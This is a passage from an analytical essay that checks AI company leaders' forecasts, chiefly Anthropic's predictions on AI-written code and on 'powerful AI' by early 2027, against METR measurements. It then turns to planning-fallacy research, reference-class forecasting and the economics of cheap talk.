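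He didn't say whose code he meant, or what counted as code. In October 2025, seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code. Amodei replied that it was doing so on many teams, but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first answer.

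Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research compared the claim with Amodei's other statements and with what Anthropic employees had told him privately. The table gives his estimates for October 2025, from Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Merged code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase.

| Whose code | What counts | Share written by AI | Was Amodei right? |
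|---|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | Merged lines | Lower than at Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% | No |
| A minority of Anthropic's teams | Merged lines | About 90% | Yes |
| Anthropic | Any useful code, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps |

The second row is the fairest test. Judging Amodei on all the world's programmers would be harsh, since his company could see only its own work and some of its customers'. People don't usually count every throwaway script when they talk about how much code an engineer has written, and a prediction about Anthropic isn't true just because it held for some of its teams. Greenblatt's 50 percent comes partly from private conversations, so it could be fairly inaccurate. Still, Amodei had put the figure at "70, 80, 90%" in September, and only the top of that range matches his prediction.

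Anthropic's later figures were higher. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created its programming agent Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months and nearly all of his colleagues' code. A company spokesperson gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that the official figure in June was "more than 80%" of the new production code that Anthropic merged. Although "more than 80%" could include 90%, Anthropic would probably have reported 90% if it could, since its head had publicly predicted that figure.

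Greenblatt expected AI to be writing 90 percent of merged code at Anthropic 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction. Amodei's range ended at six months, so the slippage ratio would be between 1.5 and 2.5. If Anthropic had not reached 90 percent by June 2026, fifteen months after the prediction, the ratio is above 2.5. Amodei's twelve-month forecast is harder to fault because he said "may", though 80 percent is not "essentially all".

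### How a rival forecaster gains one bit

Amodei gave a range of dates without a probability, so Greenblatt had to infer one. If Amodei thought AI would most likely reach 90 percent of code in three to six months, he perhaps saw a 50 percent chance of it happening within 4.5 months, and so should have seen a higher chance within six. Greenblatt took the six-month chance to be about 65 percent. That left a 35 percent chance that AI would not reach 90 percent by then, and it did not.

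Suppose a rival had given that outcome 75 percent. The rival's gain is

log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) = log₂(2.14) = 1.1 bits

Greenblatt guesses that he would have gained a little over one bit. He thought at the time that Amodei was wrong but hadn't published a probability, so he is estimating after the fact. Even a rival who had been completely certain would have gained only 1.5 bits, because Amodei's forecast implied a fair chance of failure. If AI had reached 90 percent on time, the rival in the example would have lost 1.4 bits. One miss of this size is poor evidence that somebody is a bad forecaster. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei called the prediction true and never clearly corrected himself.

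The prediction was also about AI's share of code, which is a poor measure of progress. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's merged code, the company's employees estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 percent more productive. Programmers can now ask AI for code that wasn't worth their time to write before, such as a web page for browsing the results of one experiment. This raises AI's share of the lines much more than the value of the work. By spring 2026 Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and some of that increase must be such code.

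### What Anthropic meant by powerful AI

The second prediction matters far more. Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and would carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

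Anthropic expressed different degrees of confidence in different places, as Greenblatt pointed out in a November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research:

- In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.
- In its recommendations to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- In a blog post about those recommendations, it wrote "we expect", dropped the second half of 2027, and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay, which had not gone that far.

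"Could" is compatible with a chance of 25 percent or less, while "expect" suggests more than 50 percent. Anthropic also wrote in the recommendations, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view. Greenblatt settled on 50 percent as a reasonable reading.

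He then made the prediction falsifiable by listing what such a system should be able to do. It should be able to carry out AI research and development with practically no human help, at least as fast as people do it now. It should also be able to take over the remote part of scientific research at almost any one company or laboratory, in most fields, and to do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI could obviously do none of these things by the start of July 2027. He himself gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

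### A timetable for 2026

Anthropic published no forecasts for the months in between, so Greenblatt worked out what its view implied. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes extremely fast. He shortened its timetable by about 40 percent so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. Each speed-up in the table is how much faster every research engineer would have to work at everything, including meetings, to match the help from AI.

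| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | (starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much higher | Practically all research engineering |
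| February 2027 | | Practically all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower. He thought December 2026 would look much like March in this timetable, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long. He gave a 15 percent chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by then.

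He argued mainly from a trend in time horizons, which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked since 2025. The trend did not point to complete automation of engineering by the end of 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that task length is a measure of difficulty, and that the model often finishes several times faster than the person did.

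Greenblatt's reading of the trend was that by the end of 2026 the best model would have a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and would succeed 80 percent of the time on 3-hour tasks. Those two points determine a curve of the type that METR uses:

odds of success = (16 ÷ t)^0.83

Here t is the number of hours a person needs to do the task. The odds are 4 to 1, or 80 percent, for a 3-hour task and 0.47 to 1, or 32 percent, for one that takes a 40-hour working week.

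Progress turned out to be faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, even after METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January. In November, METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven.

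Astra's 40-hour horizon is 2.5 times the 16 hours that Greenblatt's trend implied. The gap is smaller in terms of success rates, since the trend implied success on about a third of week-long tasks and Astra managed about half. The horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would put Astra's horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours, so Astra probably beat the trend, but perhaps only just. The reanalysis also found that the doubling time hardly changed across methods of calculation.

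Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. It was therefore much easier for AI developers to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This would be a good reason to expect slower growth at longer horizons, but growth has not slowed so far.

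### Ahead of one forecast and behind the other

Greenblatt halved METR's horizons before comparing them with his timetable, because real tasks inside a company are messier than test tasks. Half of Astra's 40 hours is 20, or two and a half working days. The timetable put one-day tasks in March 2026 and two-week tasks in June, so 20 hours corresponds roughly to late April. Astra came out in September, so by this measure AI was more than four months behind the pace needed for powerful AI by March 2027. It was still well ahead of Greenblatt's own forecast, which was nearly day-long tasks at the end of the year.

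Even halving may be too generous. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their employees use AI, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the estimates, which are not METR's own measurements. If most of the gap is real, AI is much more than four months behind the timetable. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

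Judgment is another weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's November results, which included tasks without an answer key. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is its own staff's job, and the staff found none of them useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that does AI research alone has to decide what is worth measuring, so these failures matter more for Anthropic's prediction than another doubling of the time horizon on programming tasks.

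### How much faster research has become

On research speed, Anthropic's forecast looks much better. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives their measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

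Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out that this applied only to well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest.

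If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). For illustration, suppose half of the earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

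Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple economic model that treats the two as equally important is

rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Given uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten times, because the easy discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

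Either number would put Anthropic ahead of the fivefold speed-up in the timetable for September, and would mean that the outcome to which Greenblatt gave a 15 percent chance had happened. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the bottom of METR's range, better methods need to arrive only 1.6 times as fast. That takes about 2.6 times as much work, not far from the 1.75 times that Greenblatt expected.

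The employees' reports don't establish how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026), in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own speed badly. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff and used far weaker models, so the staff's error is probably smaller, but nobody has measured it. A real speed-up of between three and ten times seems most likely, which is closer to Anthropic's forecast than to Greenblatt's.

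### Which parts of the definition AI meets

Amodei's definition combines several requirements, and current systems meet some of them.

| Requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | Met |
| Builds difficult software from scratch | Met for some projects with clear goals |
| Works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks | Partly met: about half of week-long test tasks |
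| Surpasses the most capable people at anything done through a computer | Unmet: Astra failed about a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Unmet, or at least not shown outside mathematics and a few technical subjects |
| Writes extremely good novels | No agreed test |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Outsiders can't check the number of copies |

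Anthropic's optimism was most clearly justified on the mathematics requirement. Williams reported that its model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The requirement about novels has the same problem as Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction about music, because a critic can always deny that a novel is good.

None of Greenblatt's three tests is met. The most important is whether AI can do AI research practically alone. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Even on a generous reading of "leads", people were still leading most of the rest. AI's share could rise quickly, as its share of code did, but Greenblatt expected the last few percent to be the slowest because they contain whatever AI is worst at.

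### What the forecasters say now

Amodei loosened his forecast slightly in early 2026, though he did not present this as a correction. In an essay that January, he wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away but might also take considerably longer. Two years from then is January 2028, half a year past the latest date that could be called "early 2027".

Anthropic was more cautious about research speed in public than in private. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's staff wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*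 (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the time of its share offering that autumn, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused.

Greenblatt said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 percent to about 15 if June 2026 matched the fast timetable, with engineers three times as fast and AI usually finishing multi-week tasks. The speed-up may well have reached that level, but the task lengths did not, so a probability between 6 and 15 percent seems consistent with his rule. He helped Cotra with the modelling for her November essay, but he has not given a new probability for Anthropic's date.

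Other forecasters moved towards Anthropic's forecast during the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that the predictions about programming she had made on 14 January felt "much too conservative" within weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the measured acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This gives limited support to the path claim behind Anthropic's date, that AI's help with research can cover the remaining distance. The support is limited because a bottleneck in choosing what to research might not show up in benchmark scores.

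### Settling the prediction

"Early 2027" could end in April or, more charitably, in June. Greenblatt would declare the prediction false on 1 July 2027 if AI still clearly failed all three of his tests. The table shows how the result depends on the probability Anthropic meant. It assumes 6 percent for Greenblatt, the only number he has published for that date.

| Probability Anthropic meant | If powerful AI arrives in time | If it does not |
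|---|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic gains 3.1 bits on Greenblatt | Greenblatt gains 0.9 bits on Anthropic |
| 25% | Anthropic gains 2.1 bits | Greenblatt gains 0.3 bits |

Anthropic has much more to gain than to lose, because it gave a real chance to something that Greenblatt considered very unlikely. A miss would also give little information about the size of the error. Anthropic's forecast allowed about 27 months, from March 2025 to the end of June 2027. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2028, the slippage ratio will be 1.7, about the same as for the MAUD Committee's estimate of the atomic bomb. In October 2025, Greenblatt gave even odds that research engineering alone would be automated by the start of 2032, a date that would make the ratio at least 3.

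The prediction's success could be harder to recognise than its failure. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist, and a company might run such a system internally for months before releasing it to the public. Its employees would know whether the system was doing their research, but outsiders might have to rely on another assessment like METR's, with the most informative evidence removed.

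## How late the builders were, and the planning fallacy

Anthropic's date for powerful AI has not arrived yet, but most of the other builders' deadlines have passed.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Slippage ratio | Did the path claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer becomes chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | 4 | No |
| Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987: Cyc learns faster from books than from people | About 1997 | Not reached | At least 3.8 | No |
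| MAUD Committee, 1941: enough uranium-235 for a bomb | End of 1943 | First test in July 1945 | 1.6 | Mostly |
| US agencies, 1990: read the human genome | End of 2005 | April 2003 | 0.8 | For about 92% of it |
| Livermore, 2010: laser fusion ignites | September 2012 | December 2022 | About 5 | Partly |
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | September 2017 | October 2020, in Phoenix | 1.6 | He made none |
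| Musk, 2016: cars drive themselves completely | June 2018 | Not reached | Over 5 | No |
| OpenAI's researchers, 2020: larger language models keep improving | None | They did | None | Yes, but it left out reinforcement learning |
| Altman, January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None | Disputed | None | Undecided |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | "More than 80%" at Anthropic in June 2026 | Probably over 2.5 | He made none |
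| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet due | None yet | Undecided |
| Altman, October 2025: an AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | About 1 | He made none |

Simon allowed ten years for chess and it took about forty:

40 ÷ 10 = 4

The genome project began in October 1990 and promised to finish by the end of 2005, which is 15.25 years. It took 12.5:

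12.5 ÷ 15.25 = 0.8

Musk promised complete autonomy within two years, and ten and a half have passed, so his ratio of actual to promised time is at least 5.2 and grows by 0.5 every year. Before a deadline, the ratio only measures how much of the promised time has passed. Anthropic's is 0.8, because it has used 21 of the 27 months up to the end of June 2027, but that doesn't make it early.

### Why the table gives no average

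The six claims with a final ratio average 2.4. This leaves out Cyc and Musk's cars, which are overdue and have no final ratio yet. Including the three overdue claims at their current minimum ratios raises the average to 2.9, and it will keep rising until somebody reaches those goals.

The average also depends on choices that could easily have been different. Vannevar Bush's forecast for the atomic bomb has a ratio of about 1, compared with 1.6 for the MAUD Committee's. The genome's ratio is 2.1 if "complete" means reading every chromosome except Y from end to end. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), a study for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric scheme, recommends basing a forecast on at least 20 to 30 similar past projects. The table has only twelve claims, some included because they are famous, and they cover subjects as different as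 chess and DNA.

Still, most of these builders underestimated how long their projects would take, although they worked in different fields and decades. Psychologists have found the same error in people with much smaller projects.

### The inside view and the outside view

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They noticed that scientists and writers kept making this error despite having often missed their own schedules. Wishful thinking explained some of this, but people often made the same error even when they were penalized for it.

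Kahneman and Tversky thought the main cause was that people rely too much on the details of the case in front of them, even when they have few details, and too little on the record of similar cases. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel, for example, might focus on its author, style and plot and neglect how well novels usually sell.

Detailed plans mislead planners because they usually describe what happens if nothing goes wrong. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose 20 things could each delay a building, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The builder can be right that each delay is unlikely and still be late nearly two times out of three. Adding extra time helps less than it should, because people tend to stay too close to their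 original estimate.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which planners treat their project as unique. The outside view instead starts from how similar projects turned out.

Kahneman had learned the difference from his own project. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how much longer they needed, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had done from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate,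 which was about the same as everyone else's.

The team carried on and finished eight years later, a slippage ratio of about 4, and nobody ever used the book. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case a fluke, and a single story would prove little anyway. But his explanation of the team's error also fits some of the technology cases. The team had estimated its speed from the first chapters, which were the easiest, when everyone was most enthusiastic.

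### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. The researchers phoned the students and asked when they would hand in the thesis. They also asked for a date assuming that everything went perfectly and a date assuming the worst. The course coordinator recorded when each student handed in the thesis.

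| | Average days from the phone call | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| If everything went poorly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The average student took 1.6 times as long as predicted, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. The averages slightly understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

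Yet students who guessed later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). Someone who knew about the bias could have multiplied every guess by 1.6 and made fairly good forecasts. A builder's date can likewise be too early and still be informative, if the builder's errors are about as regular as the students' were.

The students might have named early dates to look good. To check, Buehler and colleagues asked other students about everyday tasks such as writing essays and cleaning a flat, and told some of them that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, the students were 74 percent sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but only 37 percent did.

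In another experiment, students thought aloud while making a prediction. Plans for the task made up 71 percent of their thoughts, and past problems only 1 percent. When asked, the students could usually remember an earlier task that had run late, but they tended to blame a temporary cause specific to that task. They more often explained a friend's lateness by something lasting about the friend.

Even a direct reminder had little effect. The researchers gave students a computer exercise to finish within one or two weeks. One group recalled that they normally finished such work about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish this exercise much earlier. They were about as overoptimistic as students who got no reminder. The bias disappeared only in a group that also had to describe how their usual pattern might repeat with this exercise. That group's predictions were right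 on average, but individual predictions missed by as many days as the other groups' did, because some students were now too pessimistic.

Outsiders made the opposite error. Buehler and colleagues gave other students information about the people doing the exercise, such as their plans or past record, and asked when those people would finish. On average, the observers predicted a date 1.7 days too late, while the people doing the work predicted one 1.3 days too early. Most outside forecasters of language models were also too pessimistic, though more likely because they did not expect scaling to work.

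Most experiments on the planning fallacy use students, who have little in common with the head of an AI company. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have found the same bias in many kinds of personal and work tasks. But few laboratory tasks take years or involve thousands of people.

### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has spent decades collecting the results of large projects such as railways, dams and Olympic Games. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that their database contains more than 16,000 projects. According to Flyvbjerg and Gardner, nearly 48 percent finished on budget, but only 8.5 percent finished on budget and on time. So fewer than one in five of the projects that finished on budget also finished on time. Only 0.5 percent of all the projects met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

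Flyvbjerg has published more detail on costs than on delays. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) reports that, on average, roads cost 24 percent more than planned, railways 40 percent more and dams 96 percent more. He thinks deliberate exaggeration explains much of the overrun in the biggest projects, alongside honest optimism.

His remedy, reference-class forecasting, turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

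1. Choose a class of similar finished projects. It has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find out how far each project missed its estimate, and arrange the results from best to worst.
3. Decide how much risk is acceptable, and adjust the new estimate to match.

For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. In 80 percent of them, the cost was no more than 32 percent over the estimate. A planner with a £100 million estimate should therefore ask for £132 million to have an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, or £115 million to have an even chance. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. For IT projects, its guidance could only suggest adding 10 to 200 percent to the estimate, because there was no proper distribution to use.

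Planners may also have good reasons to think that their project will do better than average. Kahneman and Tversky suggested correcting an estimate according to how well such estimates have predicted results in the past. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (own estimate − class average)

Predictability is 0 if past estimates were no guide at all and 1 if they were perfect. Kahneman's textbook team estimated 2 years, and the teams that finished took about 8.5. If predictability was 0.3, the corrected estimate is 8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5), or about 6.6 years. (This still ignores the 40 percent of teams that never finished, so it is a forecast only for a team that does.)

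### Hirschman's case for optimism

The economist Albert Hirschman thought it was often good that planners underestimate difficulties. In a 1967 book based on his study of eleven development projects, he described what he called the Hiding Hand, in which planners start a project because they don't see how hard it will be. When trouble comes, they are too committed to stop, and they turn out to be more inventive than they had expected. With an accurate forecast, they would never have started, and nobody would have had the benefits.

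Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*. If he was right, high costs should usually come with even higher benefits. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) reports that this happened in only a fifth of the projects.

Three critics objected. Philipp Lepenies denied that Hirschman had meant to offer a testable theory. Graham Room argued that Flyvbjerg had left out the wider effects of projects on an economy. Lavagnon Ika made the same complaint and presented his own data from a survey in which World Bank supervisors rated 161 projects they remembered. Ika found Hirschman's pattern four times as often as the planning fallacy, the reverse of Flyvbjerg's result.

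Flyvbjerg answered that Hirschman had said people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency that anyone can check. He cited a review that found wider effects, where they exist, usually add only 10 to 20 percent to a transport project's benefits. His most convincing reply is to Ika. The supervisors were judging from memory on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would have shown more successes than failures.

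Flyvbjerg's own test has a weakness too, since it measured benefits only in the first year of operation. He and Sunstein say that projects with a poor first year usually do poorly later, but that may not be true of a new technology that people take a decade to learn to use.

This dispute matters less than it seems for judging a builder's date, because Hirschman agreed that planners underestimate difficulties. He disagreed about whether the project is worth doing anyway. He also described how planners come to overlook the difficulties. Some present a project as the simple application of a technique that has worked elsewhere. Others create the illusion that "the 'experts' have already found all the answers" and that the plan only needs to be carried out. This is very close to claiming a known path, and Hirschman considered it a sign that people had not yet understood the problem.

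### Slow steps and missing steps

Research on the planning fallacy is mostly about tasks such as finishing a thesis or building a road, where people know the steps but misjudge how long they take. Someone building AGI may also have left out a step that nobody has identified.

Flyvbjerg would probably warn against treating AI as a special case. He reports that IT managers who consider their projects unique do significantly worse than others, and argues that records of past projects already include surprises, because whatever went wrong affected the final result. His favourite example is the Apollo programme, where NASA's leaders refused to regard the moon landing as exceptional and insisted that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. They were right about the path, but they still raised their engineers' cost estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion to allow for surprises, and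 the programme finished on budget.

But the inventors of the method acknowledged its limits. Kahneman and Tversky called some predictions, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, "essentially unique" because there is hardly any record to consult. Flyvbjerg admitted in 2006 that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) rules the method out even for nuclear power stations if their designs are radically different. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) warns that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent.

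Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution, which was to compare overruns instead of costs. Even if two inventions have nothing else in common, the percentage by which each estimate was wrong can be compared. The slippage ratio works the same way, so a chess program and a genome project can go in one table, but it can't distinguish a delay caused by a slow step from one caused by a missing step.

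As a simple model, suppose a project has five known steps and its builders allow a year for each. They may underestimate every step, or they may complete all five on time and then find that they need another idea. In the second case, assume they have a 10 percent chance of finding the idea in each year after that.

| What goes wrong | Years taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 |
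| Every step takes 1.6 times as long as planned | 8 | 1.6 |
| An idea is missing, and they find it after 7 years | 12 | 2.4 |
| An idea is missing, and they find it after 20 years | 25 | 5 |

Builders who are missing an idea have about an even chance of finding it within seven years, and a one in eight chance of still looking after twenty. So the delay is very hard to predict, even for someone who knows that an idea is missing.

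The two errors also look different during the work. If every step is slow, the first one takes 1.6 years instead of one, and anyone can then correct the rest of the schedule. If an idea is missing, the builders are exactly on time for five years, so their forecast looks reliable just before it fails.

The cases fit this model fairly well. The bomb and the genome, where the path claims mostly held, have ratios of 1.6 and 0.8. Where the claims failed or held only in part, the ratios range from 3.8 to over 5. But this comparison is partly circular, because a long delay makes people more likely to conclude that something was missing. It is hard to say, for example, whether Musk's engineers lacked an idea or just had a lot of known work left.

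If AI builders are about as optimistic as the students, multiplying a lab's predicted time to AGI by 1.6 would correct for the ordinary planning fallacy. It would not be nearly enough if the lab's claim to know a path to AGI is false.

### When the product speeds up the work

Unlike bridge builders, AI companies now use what they have already built to develop what comes next. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

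An acceleration of that size could cancel out the planning fallacy. At 1.9 times the old pace, the project whose builders planned for five years but had eight years of work ahead of them would finish in 4.2 years, about 0.8 times the planned duration. At 1.3 times the old pace it would take 6.2 years and still be late, and at 3 times it would take 2.7. These figures assume that the pace jumps at once and then stays constant, but it could keep rising, or fall back as the easy improvements run out.

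METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which are mostly known steps. If an idea is missing and AI doesn't help find it, the builders in the model finish their five steps in 2.6 years instead of five, but may then wait just as long for the idea. Reaching that obstacle sooner also gives them less time to prepare for it.

It is still uncertain whether AI can find missing ideas. It clearly can in mathematics, where it has helped solve problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The evidence is weaker in AI research. For example, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who had no use for them. A research team may also need months of experiments to learn whether an idea about AI is any good.

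A forecaster also has to avoid counting the acceleration twice. Anthropic's date for powerful AI already assumes that AI will do more and more of the research. If the company expected its models to double the pace of research and they have, that is a reason to keep the date, not to bring it forward. The genome project's 15-year plan likewise assumed that sequencing would become much cheaper, and the project finished early only because sequencing improved even more than planned.

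## Who speaks, and what they gain: incentives and selection

The planning fallacy is an honest mistake, but the heads of AI companies can also gain money, staff and political influence from the dates they give, so they might name an early date without believing it. Even if they all believe what they say, the people who run and staff these companies are not a random sample of those who could judge the question, and journalists don't quote them at random.

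### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, true or false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would make the speaker lose a lot if the claim behind it were false.

Suppose a strong lab has an 80 percent chance of building AGI within three years, and a weak lab has a 10 percent chance. Each knows its own chance, but investors can't tell the labs apart. A lab gains $5 billion if investors believe it is the strong one. If a press release is enough to convince them, both labs will issue the same one, and investors still won't know which lab is strong.

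Now suppose investors believe only a lab that promises to pay $10 billion if it fails.

| | Strong lab | Weak lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing | 20% | 90% |
| Gain from being believed | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost of the promise | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Net result of promising | Gains $3 billion | Loses $4 billion |

If the penalty is between about $5.6 billion (5 ÷ 0.9) and $25 billion (5 ÷ 0.2), only the strong lab will make the promise, so investors can tell the two labs apart. With a smaller penalty the weak lab would promise too, and with a larger one even the strong lab would refuse.

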